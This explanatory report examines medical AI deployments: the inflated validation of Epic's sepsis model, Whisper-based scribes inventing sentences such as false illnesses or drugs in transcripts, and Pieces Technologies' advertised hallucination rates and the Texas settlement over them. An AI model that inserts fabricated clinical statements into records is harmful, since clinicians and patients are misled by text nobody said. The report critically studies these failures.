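The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's order for them could push a patient's score over the cut-off. If the patient had sepsis, a researcher who looked at the whole stay would count the alert as correct, even though it gave the doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much late alerts inflate the results. They took 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used the highest score from each. They then repeated the analysis twice, first excluding scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, then those from after the first sign of treatment, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

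| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model's performance on the same patients falls from very good to slightly worse than guessing. The middle row is close to the 2021 result, which was too favorable. In 85% of the septic cases, treatment had begun before the patient met the formal criteria, so many of the scores in that row also came too late.

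Some of the drop occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no inputs that depended on a doctor's orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect of a model that relies partly on doctors' orders. The simple model performed about as well as Epic's, which hundreds of hospitals were using.

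Two public emergency departments in Houston had a similar experience. Their health system switched on the first version of the model in December 2022, a month after Epic released its replacement. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, followed 145,885 visits over the next year. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The exact figures are less certain because the alerts were live and may have prompted some of the orders the researchers used to define sepsis.

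### Why the results differ between hospitals

A result from one hospital might not hold at others. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

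The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to detect among very sick people. A patient on chemotherapy can have a fever and abnormal blood counts for other reasons, while the same readings stand out in someone who came in with a broken wrist. They concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. This is a drawback for a sepsis alarm, because it works least well where sepsis is most common. Michigan's figures come from a large academic centre, so they may understate how well the model works in a small community hospital. Nine hospitals are too few to separate these factors, which tend to occur together.

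### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition of sepsis. Citing documents it had obtained, STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic was now recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Epic had supplied the first version with fixed weights.

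*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) was the first large test of the new version. The study followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. Its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the central fault of the first version seems to be largely gone.

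*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at three hospitals near Boston, using the version without local training. All three teams in the table below defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria. The last column gives the positive predictive value at a cut-off that catches roughly 60% of cases.

| Study | Local training | AUC per hospital stay | Positive predictive value |
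|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, nine hospitals | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, three hospitals | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Most alerts are still false, and the burden looks heavier when researchers count every reading instead of only the highest score per stay. Counting every reading is closer to what staff experience. Using this method, Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC dropped to 0.62. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alarm often silences a later alert that would have mattered.

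It is unclear from these results how much local training adds, since the version without it scored 0.86 per stay, within the range of the locally trained versions. Local testing is easier to justify. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems in the prospective study needed a cut-off of 14 and another 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or receive too many alerts. At Michigan, the study had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the scores without one.

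Mass General Brigham ran the new version of Epic's sepsis model for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores before it considered using them. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

None of these tests measured whether fewer patients died. Epic says that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina after it adopted the model, and by 7% at Yale. The published Prisma study used billing codes to identify patients and compared death rates before and after the alert, a method that Dutta and colleagues warn is prone to bias. For example, if 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die one year, the death rate is 20%. If an alert then leads staff to record 25 milder cases as well, all in patients who would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 16% even though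 the same number of patients die. The Prisma result may be real, but a study of this kind can't rule out that explanation.

### Payments for adoption

In July 2021, a month after the Michigan paper, STAT reported that Epic had been paying hospitals that adopted its algorithms. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that Epic started in 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for adopting Epic's predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades, and some health systems had received up to $1 million. Glenn Cohen, a health law specialist at Harvard, objected that Epic would "crow about" its adoption rates when it was essentially paying for them. He added that Epic had not published its criteria for awarding the money.

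Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and encouraged features that save lives. To join, a hospital needed an early-warning model for sepsis, because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals, but it could use another vendor's model or build its own.

This weakens the charge but doesn't remove it. A hospital that chose a rival's model would probably have had to pay for it and connect it to Epic's records, while Epic's own model was free and already there. A formally neutral rule would therefore still have steered most hospitals towards Epic. The payments show that Epic created a financial incentive to adopt models like this one before anyone had independently validated its own, but not how many hospitals responded to it. Epic also rewarded other upgrades, and hospitals had other reasons to want a sepsis alarm, since federal agencies judge them on how they handle the disease.

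Epic's motive for giving the model away is less obvious. The most likely reason is that useful extras make a records system more attractive and harder to leave, but Epic has not said so, and nobody has published internal documents like the Watson slides that would show its reasoning. There is also no public evidence that Epic knew how poorly the model ranked patients when it started the payments. Its choice of billing codes could have been an honest mistake, and it eventually replaced the model with a better one. Its position on testing is harder to defend, because it maintained that every hospital had to validate the model before using it while paying hospitals to adopt a model.

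## OpenAI's Whisper in medical transcription

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, reached medicine through another company, whereas Epic built its sepsis model and supplied it to hospitals itself. OpenAI released Whisper for free in September 2022 for others to build on, but advised against using it in high-risk domains. Nabla built an AI scribe on it anyway. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's product. The company estimated that the product had transcribed seven million visits.

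Nabla's scribe uses a speech model based on Whisper to transcribe the conversation. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript for the doctor to edit and approve. Like other generative models, Whisper sometimes hallucinates, producing statements that are untrue or absent from the source. If the transcript contains a sentence that nobody spoke, the language model may treat it as something the patient said.

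### How Whisper turns sound into text

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The software cuts a recording into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of each pitch's strength over time. The model's encoder turns the chart into a numerical summary of the sound. Its decoder then writes the text one word or piece of a word at a time, basing each on both the summary and the text it has already written.

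The decoder is therefore a language model that also uses sound. This helps when the sound is unclear. If a cough drowns out the last word of "I take it twice a day", the decoder can supply "day" from the context. During a pause, though, the decoder gets almost no information from the sound and may keep adding words that commonly come next. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in Whisper's model card, a document describing the model's uses and limits. Hugging Face's *Whisper* reproduces the card with some additions.

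The training data influences what false text the model adds. Early versions of Whisper added guesses at speakers' names because many online transcripts include them, and OpenAI trained the model to stop. Whisper still sometimes ends a transcript with "Thank you for watching!", probably because so many online videos end that way.

OpenAI trained Whisper to produce a special marker when a segment contains no speech, but Radford and colleagues found that the marker alone was unreliable. They added a second condition, so the software treats a segment as silent only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the generated text is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than about 37% per word. An invented sentence can therefore stay in the transcript if it is fluent enough to have a high probability under the model.

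By December 2022, Radford and colleagues had publicly listed "complete hallucination" among Whisper's remaining faults. Nabla launched its scribe the following year.

The word error rate, the usual measure of a speech model's accuracy, does little to reveal this problem. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the transcript of a 1,500-word visit is perfect except for an invented eight-word sentence about an allergy, its word error rate is about 0.5%, which would be an excellent score.

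### How often it invented text

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured hallucinations directly, using recordings from AphasiaBank. This research archive holds interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 speakers into 13,140 clips, each about one sentence long, and ran every clip through Whisper twice in April and May 2023.

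The researchers looked for hallucinations by running each clip through Whisper twice and comparing the transcripts. Whisper transcribes real speech in much the same way each time, but the text it invents tends to vary. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers searched for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. This method misses any invented text that Whisper repeats word for word, so their count is probably too low.

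Researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips. A press article, *Doctors Are Using AI to Transcribe Conversations With Patients* (Shibu, 2024), reported that 312 of the 13,140 clips contained hallucinations, but 312 is the number of faulty transcripts, and each clip had two transcripts.

| What is counted | Faulty | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that went wrong at least once | 187 | 13,140 | 1.4% |
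| Transcripts from both runs | 312 | 26,280 | 1.2% |
| Press version: faulty transcripts divided by clips | 312 | 13,140 | 2.4% |

Both correct rates fit the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary. The totals also imply that 125 clips had errors in both runs and 62 in only one.

The researchers judged 38% of the faulty transcripts harmful. The harmful content was violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19% of all faulty transcripts; made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%; and the language of a false authority, such as a link to a website, in 8%. A few transcripts fell into more than one group. The researchers judged only the text and did not observe harm to anyone. In a medical note, made-up illnesses and treatments would matter most. Burke and Schellmann give the example of a drug that doesn't exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics". A doctor would probably notice that one, but might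 miss an invented mention of a real drug.

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses seem to explain much of the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. When the researchers controlled for pauses and the number of words, aphasia no longer had a statistically significant effect. They suggest that the problem could extend to anyone who speaks haltingly, such as very elderly people and those speaking a second language, groups that include many patients.

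Whisper had improved by December 2023, when it still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 clips. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies hallucinated on none of the 187. That comparison favours the rivals because the researchers had picked the clips for Whisper's failures, which excluded any clip on which only a rival failed.

### What this means for Nabla's version

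Koenecke and colleagues tested standard Whisper, but Nabla uses a modified version. In a blog post after the Associated Press story, Nabla (2024) said that it had spent three years and $5 million on this version, which it trained on 7,000 hours of annotated audio from medical visits. It also said that its software splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to check each one against the transcript and the patient's details. According to the company, professional scribes evaluate every new version of the software, and the clinician reviews each note soon after the visit.

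The study's rate can't be carried over to this product. The extra training may have removed most of the hallucinations, or real visits may be harder to transcribe than interviews because they contain long silences while a doctor types or listens to a patient's chest. The rate also applies to clips of about ten seconds. A 15-minute visit contains 90 such clips, so a rate of 1.2% per clip would produce about one invented passage per visit on average. Nabla said that after nine million visits nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue. Clinicians would probably have complained if its product had performed like the Whisper of spring 2023, although they can only report the inventions they notice.

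Two days after its first post, Nabla (2024) announced that its model had produced no hallucinations on the study's 187 clips, after three rounds of human review. This is good news, but the test is weak for the same reason as the comparison with Google and the others. Ordinary Whisper had already improved to 12 failures on these clips, so the fair comparison is between 12 and zero. Testing all 13,140 clips would have been more informative, and testing recordings of real visits better still. Nabla promised to publish its code, but the code was still missing from a 2026 copy of the post.

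The fact check can catch a statement that the language model adds while drafting the note, because the transcript won't support it. But if the speech model has put an invented sentence into the transcript, the check will find support for it there. The patient's details might expose an obvious contradiction, such as a pregnancy in an elderly man, but they are less likely to expose a plausible invention, such as a week of headaches.

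The Associated Press did not test Nabla's product either. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who had worked with Whisper. One had found hallucinations in eight of ten transcripts of public meetings, and another in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. These rates are far above 1%, perhaps because longer recordings give the model more chances to make errors. Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence, and they pointed out that medical confidentiality makes the effects hard to study. Their investigation is also not fully independent of *Careless Whisper*, because Schellmann co-wrote both and the Pulitzer Center helped pay for both.

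### The deleted recordings

A recording of the visit would show whether the patient said what is written in the note. Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the company's product erases the audio for "data safety reasons". According to Nabla, the software processes the sound in small chunks and discards each one, so a full recording never exists. The company keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days by default. After that, the note in the patient's record may be the only written account of the visit.

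William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." The loss affects research as well as individual patients. Michigan's researchers could test Epic's sepsis model on old hospitalisations because the hospital still had the data that went into each score. Nobody can count Nabla's hallucinations in last year's visits in the same way. Nabla monitors errors through clinicians' edits and complaints, which cover only the errors clinicians catch.

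Nabla argues that storing the audio of every visit by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and says clinicians told it so. A clinician can save the audio of a particular visit if the employer's policy permits and the patient agrees. The argument is serious, because a leaked recording of someone describing their drinking or their marriage could do more damage than a leaked note. Doctors also wrote notes for generations without recording anyone, though no software was adding sentences to those notes.

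Deleting the audio is common practice. Heidi Health, another scribe company, discards it once the transcript exists, and so does OpenAI in ChatGPT's recording feature, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. Abridge, a competitor of Nabla's, lets each health organisation set how long it keeps recordings, according to its help page *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment*. If Nabla kept audio for the same 14 days as the transcripts, with consent, a hospital could check a random sample of notes against the audio before it was deleted. Deletion also spares a vendor from having its errors counted, but privacy is enough to explain it, and there is no public evidence of another motive.

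### Warnings that bind nobody

In Whisper's model card, OpenAI recommended against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", without naming medicine. It also strongly recommended that users test the model thoroughly in their own setting before deploying it, but acknowledged that nobody can restrict a model to its intended uses once it is public.

OpenAI's repository page, *Whisper*, states that the model's code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are released under the MIT License. This standard licence allows anyone to use, change and sell the software for any purpose. A company that ignores the advice in the model card therefore does not breach the licence.

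OpenAI responded to the Associated Press story by saying it was working to reduce hallucinations. It added that its usage policies prohibit using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions, according to techcom.pages.dev's *OpenAI's Whisper transcription tool has hallucination issues, researchers say*. Those policies apply to customers of OpenAI's own services, not to someone running a downloaded copy. Nabla trained its own version, which suggests it started from the downloadable weights. Even where the policies apply, a scribe company can reply that its product only takes notes and the doctor makes the decisions.

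The warning also weakened as other companies distributed the model. OpenAI had recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but Microsoft's catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, recommends using it "with caution" in them. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use" and states that whoever downloads it assumes the risk of harm. A hospital buying a finished AI scribe may never see any of these documents.

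OpenAI's advice had some value, because competent developers could learn about the fault from it. Nabla says it trained its own model because of Whisper's known limitations. In effect, Nabla disregarded the advice to stay out of high-risk domains but partly followed the advice to test. But vendors decide for themselves whether to do even that much, and they are also trying to win customers. By February 2024, less than a year after launch, Nabla reported 20,000 users. It had also just raised $24 million and was planning a national expansion, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

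OpenAI's gain is harder to identify. It charged nothing for the downloadable model, and there is no public evidence that it courted hospitals or earned anything from Nabla. But it did want Whisper to be widely used. In *Introducing Whisper* (2022), OpenAI advertised accuracy approaching "human level" and hoped that developers would add voice features to "a much wider set of applications". Wide use improves a company's reputation and attracts developers who may later pay for its other services. OpenAI keeps these benefits if it warns against risky uses without enforcing the warning, and it can still point out that it advised against them.

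OpenAI could have offered Whisper only as a paid service and refused medical customers who had no test results to show. It would then have had some power to enforce its advice. But vendors like Nabla could not have retrained the model so freely, and outside researchers would have found it much harder to repair.

### Speech models by 2026

Researchers have since made good progress on those repairs. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut hallucinations on audio without speech by over 80% while preserving the model's accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted signals inside the model as it ran. With their method, Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 27.3% of speechless recordings, down from 86.9%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination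 Space Projection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the same version, before any repair, did so for 40.3%, so the result depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose. These percentages cannot be compared with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, which used clips of people speaking.

Fixes for Whisper help only the users who install them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper was still widely used in September 2026 and still produced sentences for audio without speech. Developers have also trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its faults. OpenAI did this too, training large-v3 mostly on audio that the previous version had transcribed.

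Models from other developers now have the same problem, which Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 was specific to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, includes a test of several newer models on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, though they had assembled the recordings themselves.

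By July 2026, Nabla served more than 100,000 clinicians and handled 40 million visits a year, HIT Consultant (2026) reported. If one note in every 10,000 contained a serious invention, 4,000 notes a year would be faulty. Nabla states in *HIPAA*, a help page named after the American health privacy law, that it still doesn't store audio by default, so most of those notes would probably have no recording to check against.

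## Pieces Technologies and its advertised error rate

Nabla responded to doubts about its scribe by testing it on 187 short clips. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software also writes in patients' records, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000 to hospitals. Hospitals can rely on that rate only if someone has read enough notes to support it. In 2024 the Texas attorney general called the rate "likely inaccurate".

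The company's main product, the "working summary", condenses a hospital patient's record into about 100 words and stays up to date inside Epic's records system, according to the trade site Hospital Management. Doctors, nurses and case managers use it when they hand over patients, make ward rounds and plan discharges. The software works from the written record, not from speech, so anyone with access to the record can check a summary against it.

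Few readers have time to compare a summary with the full chart. D Magazine reported that the attending physician can edit a summary before it enters the progress note. But the company advertised savings of 30 minutes to two hours per user per shift, and users presumably save much of that time by not reading the full chart, which they would need to notice a false statement. Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land, one of the hospitals using the product, cited the low percentage of edits as a sign of quality, but the percentage would also be low if nobody checked the summaries.

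### Two names for one number

Seven months after the software went live, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. The company put the "severe hallucination rate" at less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and also wrote this as "<.001". Later that year, Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* gave an "observed" rate of less than 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

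The software may have improved that much in a few months. Or someone may have mistakenly added a percent sign to ".001", which turns one in 1,000 into one in 100,000. The first announcement didn't give the number of errors or of notes reviewed, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The company has stood by the lower figure.

The Texas settlement covers two advertised figures, which Healthcare Dive quotes as a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000. These are the same number, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. A buyer could easily take them for separate findings and assume that "critical" errors are more serious and rarer than "severe" ones. Either the two terms mean the same thing, or the figures are too coarse to show a difference between them.

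By September 2024, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At a rate of one in 100,000, about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination, compared with about 5,400 at one in 1,000, the rate the company first announced.

### What counts as severe, and who decides

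If a summary states that an elderly patient lives with her daughter when she lives alone, a surgeon might call the error trivial, but a case manager planning her discharge might rely on it and send her home without help. Whether the error counts as severe depends on how severity is defined and who applies the definition, so a hospital would need to know both to use the advertised rate.

Even experts looking for the same thing often disagree. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts searched 100 AI-written summaries for statements that the source text did not support. They found 114, but before discussing them had agreed on only about six in ten. They also found 286 in 100 summaries written by doctors. The doctors may have known facts that were missing from the text the experts used for checking, so they had not necessarily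 invented anything. A vendor that counts every unsupported word will report a far higher rate than one that counts only dangerous falsehoods.

Results from other software suggest that Pieces' figure would require a narrow definition of "severe". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-drafted notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about one sentence in 155. The evaluation covered 18 experimental set-ups of other software, so it doesn't disprove Pieces' figure. But if "severe" meant roughly what those clinicians meant by "significant", Pieces' product would have to be hundreds of times more reliable than the software they tested.

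A hallucination rate also excludes other errors that matter to patients, such as leaving out a penicillin allergy or copying a mistake from the chart. The same clinicians found omissions at a rate of 3.45%. Pieces compared its hallucination rate with studies in which as many as 10% of medical records contained serious factual errors, but its software relies on medical records and can repeat their errors.

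### How many notes somebody would have to read

Showing that an event is very rare takes a very large sample. If one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, a reviewer who reads 100,000 summaries chosen at random has a 37% chance of finding none. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is lower than that.

If each note has a probability *p* of containing an error, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask for 95% confidence, which here means reading enough notes that the chance of finding no errors would be at most 5% if the true rate were as high as *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. By this rule, known as the rule of three, the highest plausible error rate after *n* notes without an error is about 3/*n*.

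| Notes read, with no severe error found | Highest rate still plausible | Claim this would support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | None that Pieces made |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | The rate announced in August 2023 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The rate in the Texas settlement |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | The rate Pieces said it was "on track" to reach |

The first row is typical of published research. Stanford University (2026) reported on a pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries. Researchers checked 100 summaries and found a hallucination rate of 2% and no severe harm. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of severe harm as high as three in 100 summaries.

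The 300,000 notes must also be free of severe errors. If reviewers find one, they need about 474,000 notes to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the definition of "severe", because reclassifying a single error from "moderate" to "severe" can invalidate it.

The two experts in *A Data-Centric Approach* each spent 20 hours on 100 AI-written summaries, or 12 minutes per summary. At that pace, one person would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years, to read 300,000 summaries. In another study, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label an AI-generated summary, which would raise the total to 230 working years. Those summaries were longer than Pieces', so the lower estimate is probably closer. The company's original claim of one in 1,000 would have been much easier to support,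 because it required only 3,000 clean notes, which one person working full-time could read in 15 weeks at 12 minutes each.

### How Pieces checked its summaries

A company spokesperson described a cheaper method to Healthcare Dive. Pieces picks summaries at random. A second AI system, which the company calls adversarial, compares each summary with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the hallucinations are severe, corrects them and comments on the changes.

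This is a sensible way to find errors, since it directs scarce medical attention to the most suspicious notes. But it can understate the error rate, because the physician sees only what the second system flags, and any error the system misses goes uncounted. The measured rate's accuracy therefore depends on the system's sensitivity. If the system catches 60% of severe hallucinations, the company would have to screen 500,000 summaries without a confirmed error, rather than 300,000, to support its advertised rate. If it catches 10%, the company would have to screen three million.

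Pieces could estimate the sensitivity by planting known errors in test summaries and counting how many the system flags. The estimate could be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Two language models can also make the same mistake, such as misreading an abbreviation. Having physicians read a random sample of unflagged summaries would help with both problems, but a sample of a few thousand could only rule out error rates above roughly one in 1,000.

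The spokesperson's account does not include the second system's sensitivity or the number of summaries screened. It also does not specify whether the advertised rate counts errors before or after the physician corrects them. That distinction matters because staff use the summaries in real time and may act on one before anyone has reviewed it.

Pieces also guaranteed a low error rate by contract and audited it through its own SafeRead programme. A guarantee gives a hospital some protection if it can show a breach, but here the seller measured the rate itself. The company published a more checkable result for its predictions of when patients would go home, since hospitals record when each patient leaves. Pieces Technologies' *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024) reports 70,388 of these predictions, with an adjusted success rate of 73.7%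 for discharges predicted for that day or the next. The case study gives no error rate for the summaries.

### The Texas settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the settlement on 18 September 2024. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), his office accused Pieces of deploying its products at several Texas hospitals after making false and misleading statements about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major hospitals in the state were sending the company patient data in real time.

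Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law under which a company may not misrepresent a service in order to sell it. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles With Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes, but Pieces paid nothing. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which it admitted no wrongdoing and accepted several duties for five years:

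- If it advertises an accuracy measure, it must disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, it can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.
- It must warn its customers, including new ones, about uses of its products that it knows could cause harm.
- It must inform its directors and employees of the order and submit to monitoring.

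The company can ask Texas to end the agreement after one year.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it had given investigators an interview and extensive documents, including its classification system, supporting evidence and calculations. The investigators therefore knew much more about the method than a hospital could learn from an advertisement. But the attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated, and its announcement did not include a separate estimate of the error rate. Its conclusion that the figures were "likely inaccurate" is informed, but outsiders can't check either that conclusion or the company's claim.

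### The company's objections

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", according to a statement Alder quotes in *The HIPAA Journal*, and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports the company's objections that the agreement concerns only how Pieces reported hallucination rates, that it does not mention product safety, and that there is no evidence the public was ever at risk.

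The company has a point about the announcement, which, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database, states that the investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", whereas the agreement records allegations that the company denies. The last objection is weaker, because four hospitals were using the summaries to care for patients, and if the error rate was higher than advertised, their staff had reason to check the summaries more carefully than they did. Neither side has published evidence that a summary harmed a patient.

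Pieces also argued that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that the company had spent years building its own. The industry did lack a common system, and largely still does. Bednarczyk et al. (May 2026) wrote that structured methods for assessing the risks of such summaries "remain limited". They proposed a method that scores each type of failure by how often it occurs, how much harm it could do and how easily staff would detect it. Other vendors also use their own definitions. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, for example, grades unsupported claims by severity. But without a common standard, buyers learn even less from a rate alone, so Pieces' argument supports the disclosure that Texas required.

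An accuracy figure that no competitor can match helps a company sell its product, and Pieces was looking for both customers and investors. It announced $25 million in new funding about a week before the settlement. One prominent investor was Children's Health, a Texas hospital group that already used the product, so at least one customer had a financial interest in the company's success. Pieces therefore had an incentive to advertise a very low error rate, but this doesn't show that anyone there knew the rate was wrong. A misplaced percent sign or too much faith in the second AI system could have produced the same figure without any intent to deceive.

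### What consumer-protection law can reach

Consumer-protection law allowed Texas to act before a patient was hurt or a medical regulator decided whether the software was a device, because a state lawyer needs only a claim and grounds for doubting it. That makes the law hard to use against a vendor that advertises no figure. Pieces must disclose its definitions and methods only if it uses measures such as an error rate in its marketing, so it could comply by dropping them, though it would still have to warn customers about harmful uses.

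The law on deceptive advertising also can't settle whether the product is safe enough. If Pieces had truthfully advertised one severe hallucination in 50 summaries, the claim would have been lawful even though the software would have been alarming. Texas did not require the company to reach any particular error rate, test the product on patients' records or withdraw it. Those matters fall under device law if the product's intended use brings it under that law, and are otherwise left to hospitals.

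The company kept growing after the settlement. MetroHealth, a hospital system, announced in 2025 that it would deploy the software for inpatients and outpatients. Pieces had generated 6.7 million summaries by then. Smarter Technologies bought the company the same year, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

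Texas has kept using the same law against technology companies. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes suits against Hisense, over televisions that the state calls surveillance devices, and against TikTok, over videos shown to minors. Neither suit concerns the accuracy of an AI product.

Hospitals can ask the questions in the settlement without an attorney general. Kelley Drye, a law firm, suggests that buyers use the settlement's terms to vet vendors. Public buyers could do the same, though Ontario relied heavily on vendors' own statements when it bought AI scribes. A hospital considering Pieces could have started by asking how many summaries a doctor had read in full, including those the second system did not flag.

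## Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before it recommended them to doctors, and its evaluators found errors in notes from all 20 products it later approved. The province therefore had evidence that most of Watson's and Epic's customers lacked when they adopted those products. But the results barely affected the decision, because the accuracy of the notes counted for only 20 of 530 points.

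Ontario's doctors had complained about paperwork for years, which gave the province a reason to want AI scribes. In 2024 OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association that helps doctors adopt digital tools, led an evaluation study. OntarioMD reported that doctors in the study spent 70% to 90% less time on paperwork and almost four fewer hours a week on administrative work. These figures don't measure how many errors the notes contained. OntarioMD's *Sustainable implementation of AI* (2025) records that by January 2025 the Ministry of Health had asked Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, to qualify several vendors.

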